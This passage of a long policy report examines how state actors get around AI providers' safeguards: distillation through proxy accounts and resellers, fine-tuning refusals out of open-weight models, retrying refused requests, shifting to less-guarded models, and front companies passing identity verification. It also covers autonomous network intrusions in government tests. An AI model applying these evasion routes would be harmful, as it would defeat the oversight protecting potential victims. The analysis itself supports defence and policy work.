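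The requests looked ordinary partly because they came from Moonshot's own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic judges likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force.

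These users had not tried to get round Anthropic's rules, because they didn't know they were using Claude. If its supplier does the hiding, a state body can therefore use a model that users in its country are not allowed to buy.

### The Chinese response

All the account figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to them with high confidence but has published only some of its evidence. The American agencies also name Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and describe the same kind of resellers. Their advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August.

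Alibaba had not answered the Global Times's request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper published Chen and Zhang's article on 25 June. Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technological progress and said distillation was common throughout the industry. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

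China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July, after American officials had threatened sanctions. It said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that there was no actual evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The second point may be true, but it doesn't address the use of fake accounts and stolen cards. The statement came before Anthropic published its September figures, so it isn't a response to them.

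### How companies respond to returning operators

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation and act against the whole network, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. An operator that loses 350 accounts a day can replace them as it goes, but one that loses all 3,500 at once has to stop and rebuild, unless it has a second pool in reserve, as Alibaba did. The drawback is that the accounts keep working while Anthropic maps the network.

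Shared proxy networks complicate attribution. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Closing such a network shuts out several organisations at once, but its traffic alone doesn't show which of them made a given request.

Companies also look for behaviour that stays the same when an operator changes accounts. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for customers who use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and volumes typical of a large business. These signs are more useful for finding distillers and resellers than propagandists. A translator in a provincial propaganda office may need only a few dozen requests a day, so investigators have to recognise the content or routine of the requests, as they did with the batches of headlines in Bangladesh.

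Another defence is to make the answers less useful. The agencies suggest subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen conversations less valuable for training. Distillers have adapted to such measures by checking the quality of the answers they receive. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop an operator who wants fifty comments on electricity prices, because the operator needs only the comments.

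Pressure on resellers could affect all of these users. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests analysing network data from the services that pool accounts, which it says helps Google disrupt misuse. Anthropic advises customers to buy access only through authorised channels, and it can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale. But resellers can hide their ownership, as operators do. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own.

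Even a company that shuts out an operator completely may only push the work to another provider. Zhipu, another of the accused companies, turned to an older Claude model and a rival's model when Fable's safeguards got in its way. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and they recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and the services that pool access compare what they see. OpenAI's tip about the operator in Kenya shows that such sharing can work for small influence operations too, but only if one company first notices the operator and then passes on details that the operator has not already changed.

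## Open-weight models, which neither defence reaches

An operator shut out by every American provider can still download an open-weight model and run it. A model's weights are the numbers set by its training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can use the model without contacting its developer. Account-level enforcement depends on that contact. Without it, the developer has no location to check, no account to ban and no logs to investigate.

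A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, because the effects are in the weights. But people who download it can also train it further, which can weaken or remove its refusals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. A company can patch a hole in a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

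Some open models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and mentions refusals only from V4-Pro. These were occasional, and the testers got past them by retrying a few times.

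Not everyone who uses an open-weight model is out of reach, however. Many people use one through a company that hosts it, and that company has accounts to ban and can keep logs. An operator escapes this only by running the model on machines they control, and the cost of those machines depends on the size of the model:

*memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter*

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Stored at one byte each, the parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fills the memory of about 20 specialised chips with 141 gigabytes each. A government ministry can afford those chips, but few individuals can. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs only 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

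### Evidence that states run their own models

The most detailed account of a state programme using local models comes from the user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi. That user's status reports refer to AI use across the "cyber special operations", including monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. Most of the models mentioned in the reports are open-weight ones that the teams ran themselves. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

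OpenAI could not confirm this. The user was writing for superiors and may have exaggerated, and "experimented with" could mean anything from a week's trial to daily use. But the claim is modest, since both language models were free to download, and OpenAI had already caught other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

In a second case, a Chinese military researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. Anthropic linked the researcher to several research institutions, including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and calculated which to suppress first. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default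 scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic does not name this model, which was probably open-weight, though a military institute could have trained its own. Either way, no foreign company could switch it off. Anthropic's ban therefore ended Claude's help with writing the software but presumably left the finished modules working, much as the surveillance platform in Mali kept running on a local model.

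Some uses require a local model regardless of what the operator thinks of American companies. The Russian freelancers who wrote software for attack drones wanted a small language model on board each drone to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. A drone whose signals are being jammed can't rely on a connection to a server in another country.

The evidence from cyber operations is thinner. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent is a program that can direct either an open-weight or a closed model, so the finding doesn't establish which kind the attackers used.

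The police user and the military researcher became known because they also used ChatGPT or Claude. A unit that used only local models would not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records, so the public cases can't show how much state work has already moved to open models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and published test results comparing it with its main rivals. These include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model; Mistral Large 4, from a French company; and Claude Opus 5.5, which is closed.

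| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's unpublished tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |

The best open models scored higher than Opus 5.5 on the first two tests but far lower on the other two. One reason may be that developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions or similar ones end up in the training data. Amazon (2026) took the FMR-Bench tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept them out of training. These tasks are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, though Amazon has an obvious interest in how its own model ranks and may have built Ergo with similar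 tasks in mind.

Other comparisons support this reading. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models but 32nd overall in an agent-task ranking not run by Amazon, so 28 closed entries placed above it.

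For hacking, the estimates are closer together. In mid-2026, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of 4 months in the first part of 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

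Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 suggest a smaller gap. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. The CyberGym result may overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards block some security work and a blocked task could count as a failure.

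A gap measured in months is also a poor measure of what a model can do. If open models stay half a year behind while closed models improve quickly, next year's open models will still be much more capable than this year's. The gap does give defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards.

### What propaganda and intrusion require

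The gap matters much less for some state work, such as writing short propaganda comments. A thirty-word comment about electricity prices needs correct grammar, a plausible tone and the right talking point, which the operator supplies. By May 2024, OpenAI was already banning propagandists who used its models for such work, and an operator could now get similar output from a small model on a single computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, a propaganda office with one gaming computer can run a model roughly as good as the best available in late 2025.

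Better models would do little for such an office. The Takaichi campaign failed because hardly anyone saw its posts, and a better model does not give an account followers.

Ordinary open models can also translate, sort posts by theme and summarise the news for officials, at least in widely spoken languages. Writing in Syrian dialect, as Claude did for the operator pursuing Uyghurs, is harder because a model needs enough examples of a dialect to write it convincingly.

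Breaking into a network without human help is much harder because the model has to complete a long series of steps. Suppose an intrusion has 32 steps and the model can't recover from a failure at any of them. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole intrusion succeeds about 52% of the time (0.98^32). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 19% of the time. Nobody would notice that three-point difference in a batch of comments, but here it cuts the chance of success by more than half. Real attackers can retry and change course, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but a small lead in reliability still matters more in long tasks.

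AISI tests models on a simulated company network. The full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

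These results are still relevant to GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected in September 2025. On AISI's networks, an open model from June 2026 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out two months after the group was detected and was therefore newer than any Claude model it could have used. A group that wanted to repeat the campaign could probably now do so with an open model, which nobody could revoke its access to, provided it could build a similar framework around the model.

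The cost would not stop a state either. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put a long run on the simulated network at about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software maker often publishes a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who can work backwards from the fix can use the flaw in the meantime. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but it still shortens the time defenders have.

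### Why Chinese operators used ChatGPT

If open models are good enough for propaganda, it is odd that Chinese operators keep using ChatGPT. The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used an American model to write propaganda against American data centres and tariffs, although Chinese models were available and OpenAI blocks access from China. OpenAI calls the choice ironic and says it cannot determine the reason for it.

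The apparent preference for ChatGPT may not be real, because OpenAI sees only the operators who use it, and for each of them there could be many who never do. One detail in the report fits this explanation. A set of fake X accounts spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and repeatedly interacted with the accounts that criticised tariffs. OpenAI judged that they were probably part of the same network, yet none of them appeared to have posted text from its models, which would mean that someone wrote the posts by hand or with another model.

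Another possibility is that the operators thought ChatGPT wrote better for foreign readers. They wanted comments that could pass as written by Americans, and material in Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan. The Takaichi campaign, run without ChatGPT, started with a Japanese hashtag that its operators later had to replace with a more idiomatic one. Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, which suggests that even Chinese developers valued an American model's answers, though they also wanted those answers for training.

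Operators may choose hosted models as much for convenience as for quality. The team behind the data-centre campaign used a single service to write comments, draw comic strips, edit images, write code and format worksheets. Doing all of this locally would take several models, suitable computers and someone to maintain them. A provincial police programme with 300 operators can justify the expense more easily than a contractor's social media team.

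Chinese controls on speech may also hinder people working for the state. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford University, who notes that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A commercial Chinese chatbot might therefore refuse to answer a question about a banned dissident such as Li Ying, even when the person asking works for the state. Running the weights locally and retraining them would remove these refusals, but that takes skill the contractor may not have.

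Finally, the operators may not have minded being caught. OpenAI responded by closing their accounts and publicly reporting what they had done. An office that measures its success by the number of posts may see this as a minor setback, whereas an espionage group would have stronger reasons to keep its work off an American company's servers.

Convenience seems the most plausible of these explanations for the data-centre team, because it fits the range of tasks they used ChatGPT for and doesn't assume that Chinese models are bad at English. But OpenAI's records aren't enough to rule out the others. Leaked documents from a contractor, like those that exposed the Russian influence agency Politology, would be a better source because they might show which models the staff used and why.

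### Safeguards meant to survive release

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. Developers can instead keep the knowledge out by removing documents on a dangerous subject from the data before training, so that someone who later strips away the refusals can get little dangerous information from the model.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, often failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers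 saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from the filtering.

The same researchers found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was put in the prompt. A state laboratory with its own specialists and documents could supply that information, or train the model on more text than the researchers did. Filtering therefore mainly hinders people who don't already have the knowledge, and state programmes are the most likely to have it.

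Filtering training data works for specialist knowledge because that knowledge is concentrated in relatively few documents. A model trained without the literature on enhancing viruses can still write letters, translate and program. Persuasion is harder to filter out because models learn it from advertisements, opinion columns, speeches, product reviews and arguments on social media, which also teach them how people write. Removing all of this material would make a model much worse, and removing only known propaganda would leave it able to persuade.

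Hacking falls somewhere between the two. A developer could remove attack code and guides to breaking into networks from the training data, but a model that can repair programs has learned much of what it needs to attack them. Filtering might make a model less skilled with attackers' tools without preventing it from finding flaws.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become before they release it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology tasks, with access to web browsing, and at contest-style hacking challenges. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss added at most a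 little to what other open models could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

A test like this informs the decision to release a model but doesn't protect the model afterwards, and its conclusion can become outdated if attackers find better training methods than the testers used. If every developer releases models only slightly more dangerous than those already available, each new model can pass a comparison with existing ones while the overall danger keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues covered biology and hacking, so their results don't apply to propaganda.

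The leading open models showed little sign of lasting protection in the 2026 tests. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's test, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for it. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against written rules. Shieldstral helps a business that wants to run an open model responsibly, but a propaganda office can run the model without it. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

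### What distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says that the protections on Claude "do not transfer" when another company distils it without permission. This is plainly true of the classifiers and account monitoring, because they are separate systems on Anthropic's servers. It is likely but less certain for refusals. A model trained on Claude's answers could learn to refuse if those answers included refusals, but a company that wants coding and reasoning skills has good reason to discard the refusals.

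Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The explanation is that general reasoning carries over to other fields. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by guarding only its answers on dangerous topics.

Distillation has wider consequences when the copying company publishes its own model's weights. Anthropic says Alibaba's distillation campaign helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The Chinese police user mentioned Qwen2.5, an older model in the same family, and a unit that already runs one version could easily move to a later open one. Anthropic has not published enough of its research for others to check the claim, and it can't show how good the Qwen models would have been without Claude's answers.

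### The case for open release

Open weights have legitimate uses that a closed service can't fully replace. A hospital or a government department can run a model without sending its data to another company. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, as AISI does in some of its safety research. Users can also keep a downloaded model unchanged for as long as they want, without the risk that a provider will change or withdraw it.

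That independence became a more pressing concern in the summer of 2026, when the American government restricted access to Fable 5 and Anthropic limited what developers could build with the model. The opening letter of *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* argued that these actions showed how much power the government and the company have over other people's access to AI. It reported that businesses and states were speeding up efforts to secure AI "that no one else can terminate". Hostile intelligence services and small democracies both want such AI because they fear losing their supplier.

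Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Open models may be especially useful for defence because the safeguards on closed ones sometimes block legitimate security work.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated. Papadatos argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Even though both have the same model, the attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, while the hospital has to update all its systems without interrupting treatment. Papadatos concludes that companies shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly.

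Supporters of open models also question their critics' motives. One, quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), said the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. These companies do have a commercial interest, but AISI, which sells no models, agrees with them that a release can't be undone and that neither monitoring nor bans apply afterwards.

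A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, and by October Epoch AI ranked it as the leading open-weight model for hacking. A delay gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. How much this helps depends on how long the delay lasts and whether other developers also wait. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet.

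The argument for withholding model weights is strongest for hacking, where each new open model can do things that earlier ones could not. The argument is weak for propaganda, because the models that a propaganda office needs are already on thousands of computers, and keeping the next one closed would not remove them.

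## Matching what a model will do to who is asking

A company that keeps its models on its own servers can set different limits for different accounts. Under an arrangement called trusted access, the company checks who users are and what work they do, then relaxes some of the model's safeguards for them. It can also make the model refuse more often for an account with a suspicious history than for a new one.

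A simple calculation shows how this helps with dual-use requests. Suppose that helping an honest user brings a benefit *B*, helping a malicious one does harm *H*, and *p* is the probability that the user is malicious. Helping does more good than harm when

*p < B / (B + H)*

Suppose someone requests a working attack on a known software flaw, and the harm would be 99 times the benefit. The company should then help only if *p* is below 1%. If 5% of unknown users who ask for this are malicious, but only 0.2% of verified security firms are (both figures are invented), the company should refuse the first group and help the second, even though the requests are identical.

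For a milder request, where the harm is only four times the benefit, the threshold is 20%. An unknown user gets an answer, but an account that investigators think is 40% likely to be hostile does not.

The threshold also depends on the model. If a stronger model made the attack ten times as harmful, the threshold for the first request would fall to about 0.1%, and the verified firms would no longer qualify without further checks.

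### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Like the 5.1 versions, they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has fewer safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has checked.

Anthropic first released only the restricted version, Mythos, which it gave to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In a post on that expansion, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It built Fable to offer the rest of the model's abilities to everyone.

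Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme through which security teams now apply. The scheme has three tiers, for defensive work, for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and for attacks on critical systems such as power grids. An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

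The second tier, Red Team Access, requires evidence of security work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the third tier, Specialized Access.

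Anthropic continues to monitor members after approving them. It normally requires them to let it retain their data and have people review automated safety flags. For Mythos, the default retention period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers are exempt.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove members who use the programme to serve customers without separate approval. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

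### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started its scheme as a pilot alongside an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* called it "an identity and trust-based framework". The current version is part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

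| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Newest models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attacks, development of attack tools | Organisations | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Organisations | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 |
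| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | Organisations and individuals | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced authorised assessments, research on flaws | Businesses | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber |

Users need another approval on top of Red to use GPT-6 Cyber. Even for approved users, OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and in its coding app the user must also switch them on. OpenAI forbids members to resell their access, pass it to customers or test systems without the owner's permission. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't list grounds for removing members.

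OpenAI also tightens the limits for some accounts. It trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. It also widened the context its monitoring covers for those users, which should make it harder to split a task across separate conversations.

This matters because attackers can try repeatedly. In OpenAI's tests of techniques for getting past hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried Astra 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI flagged the account after three failures and then refused everything, the chance would drop to 23%. The attacker could continue with new accounts, but would need one for every three attempts.

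Both schemes concern hacking. Anthropic runs a similar programme for the life sciences, but neither company offers one for political writing, translation or the analysis of social media. Such a programme would add little, because the models already write short political comments for anyone who asks. Trusted access therefore does almost nothing against propaganda, and probably not much against surveillance.

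### What the strongest models can do without safeguards

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both models compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. Only eight months earlier, in April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

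The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. Their goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research division. AISI gave them no hints and had not planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

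GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a much shorter time than the 15.4-hour median. Constantin also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. With so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate extends from about 74% to 100%.

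The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Automated security software protected the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, so it isn't clear how well the result applies to a typical company.

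Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested the model on security objectives involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite.

Even with these limits, a $168 attack is affordable for almost any criminal group, let alone a state. Few penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission, would call 15 hours slow. The same ability is valuable to defenders and dangerous in other hands, so OpenAI offers reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to businesses approved for Daybreak Red. AISI had disabled those refusals, so its result measures the ability they are meant to block but can't show how well they block it.

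### Whether attackers stayed away from Fable

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, the period its September report covers. The safeguards on the stronger models, which Anthropic mentions in the same sentence, may well be the reason.

However, the finding covers less time than it seems to. Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July, after the American export controls, so attackers had only two months of uninterrupted access before the period ended. Attackers who were already succeeding with Opus also had little reason to switch. GTG-20006, for example, stole hundreds of gigabytes of data with the help of Anthropic's other models.

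It is also unclear what Anthropic counted. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Opus model replies instead, so Anthropic might record any misuse under Opus. "No malicious activity" is also unlikely to mean that nobody tried, since the classifier exists to block such attempts.

Limited detection is another possible explanation, because safeguards that stop obvious attempts leave the disguised ones, which are the hardest for investigators to recognise. But Anthropic caught skilled operators on its other models over the same period, and it presumably watches Fable at least as closely. A campaign on Fable could have gone entirely undetected, but a large one seems less likely than the simpler explanation that most attackers were using something else.

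Zhipu's case is more informative than those of the other accused distillers because the company changed its behaviour. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities into its own models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned instead to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

This is displacement, since Zhipu kept looking for the same abilities elsewhere, though it got less than it wanted. The value of the safeguards in such a case depends on how much worse the substitute is, and Anthropic's results suggest that the difference can be small. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. That was higher than the 61.7% scored by the previous Mythos version, Mythos 5.1, which had been the best model a few months before.

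If a company guarded only its strongest model, it would soon be offering a model at least as capable as its previous strongest with weaker protection. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by extending its verification programme to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but it can't do the same for rivals' models or open-weight ones.

Zhipu's case is also weak evidence of how spies would behave. A company collecting training data can get it from whichever model is easiest to reach, and can try again later. An espionage group in the middle of an intrusion may care more about whether the model can complete the task. To show that Fable's safeguards deter such groups, Anthropic would need to report how often accounts it later linked to known attackers tried Fable, were blocked and left.

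### False fronts and real credentials

An identity check can confirm that a person or company exists without showing what they want. Intelligence services can give their staff genuine passports in other names and hire certified testers. They can also set up real companies, as MiniMax did to run its proxy service.

Some attackers would not need a front. One member of the Chinese-speaking hacking group that Anthropic investigated had interned at a security company. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts public profiles from such reward schemes as supporting evidence, so a criminal can build part of an application by reporting flaws legitimately.

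An organisation also needs only a few clean identities to get in. Anthropic asks for details of the organisation and the person applying, and an approved organisation can add staff later without a new application. Defense Access has no default limit on users. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people, and the organisation must attest that it runs background checks. A state-run front could attest to that truthfully, since an intelligence service checks its staff more thoroughly than most employers do.

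Verification still makes deception harder. GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for cybersecurity firms and didn't have to prove it. To make the same claim through the verification programme, it would have to produce a firm with a track record. An operator can replace ordinary accounts within days, but replacing a small testing firm would take at least a year, because such firms must have been registered for that long. A state could prepare several front companies in advance, but it would then have reason to save them for operations important enough to justify losing them.

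Monitoring customers after approval therefore matters at least as much as the check itself. If a front company behaves like a testing firm until it attacks a foreign ministry, investigators can compare the record of what it did with what it said it would do. That comparison is harder for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This suits a bank that worries about leaks, but an adversary that became a customer would hold the evidence of its own misuse.

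### Approved organisations as targets

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to break into an organisation that has passed them. GTG-50020, Anthropic's name for the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model, tried something similar and failed.

The failure is encouraging, but GTG-50020 spent only about four days on the attempt, and a state could spend months on the same targets. More organisations also have access now, and a small risk at each one quickly adds up to a large overall risk. Suppose each of 150 approved organisations had a 1% chance a year, an invented figure, of a breach that exposed the model. If the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 78%.

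Anthropic's membership conditions partly address this. Members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. ShinyHunters criminals used one stolen key for three weeks, which weekly replacement would have cut short. But some attackers can take over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, well within a key's seven-day life. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

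Anthropic also limits what members' own customers can do. A security firm may use Claude for a client if its staff review the results and the client never prompts the model. The firm may also apply to build a defensive product in which customers can't direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers prompt the model freely. These rules matter more as Mythos spreads through other companies' software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Anthropic's work with partners to integrate the model into tools that defenders already use.

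### What verification costs honest users

A researcher with a passport and a public record can get access with little trouble. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, "under their own name". Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

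People in excluded countries can't apply. Anthropic's programme requires a paid account, and the company blocks Iran. Someone in Tehran could not legitimately use Claude to take apart the fake prayer-times extension that an Iranian unit used to harvest identities, even though this would be valuable defensive work. The programme's page lists no barred nationalities, so an Iranian living in Berlin could presumably apply.

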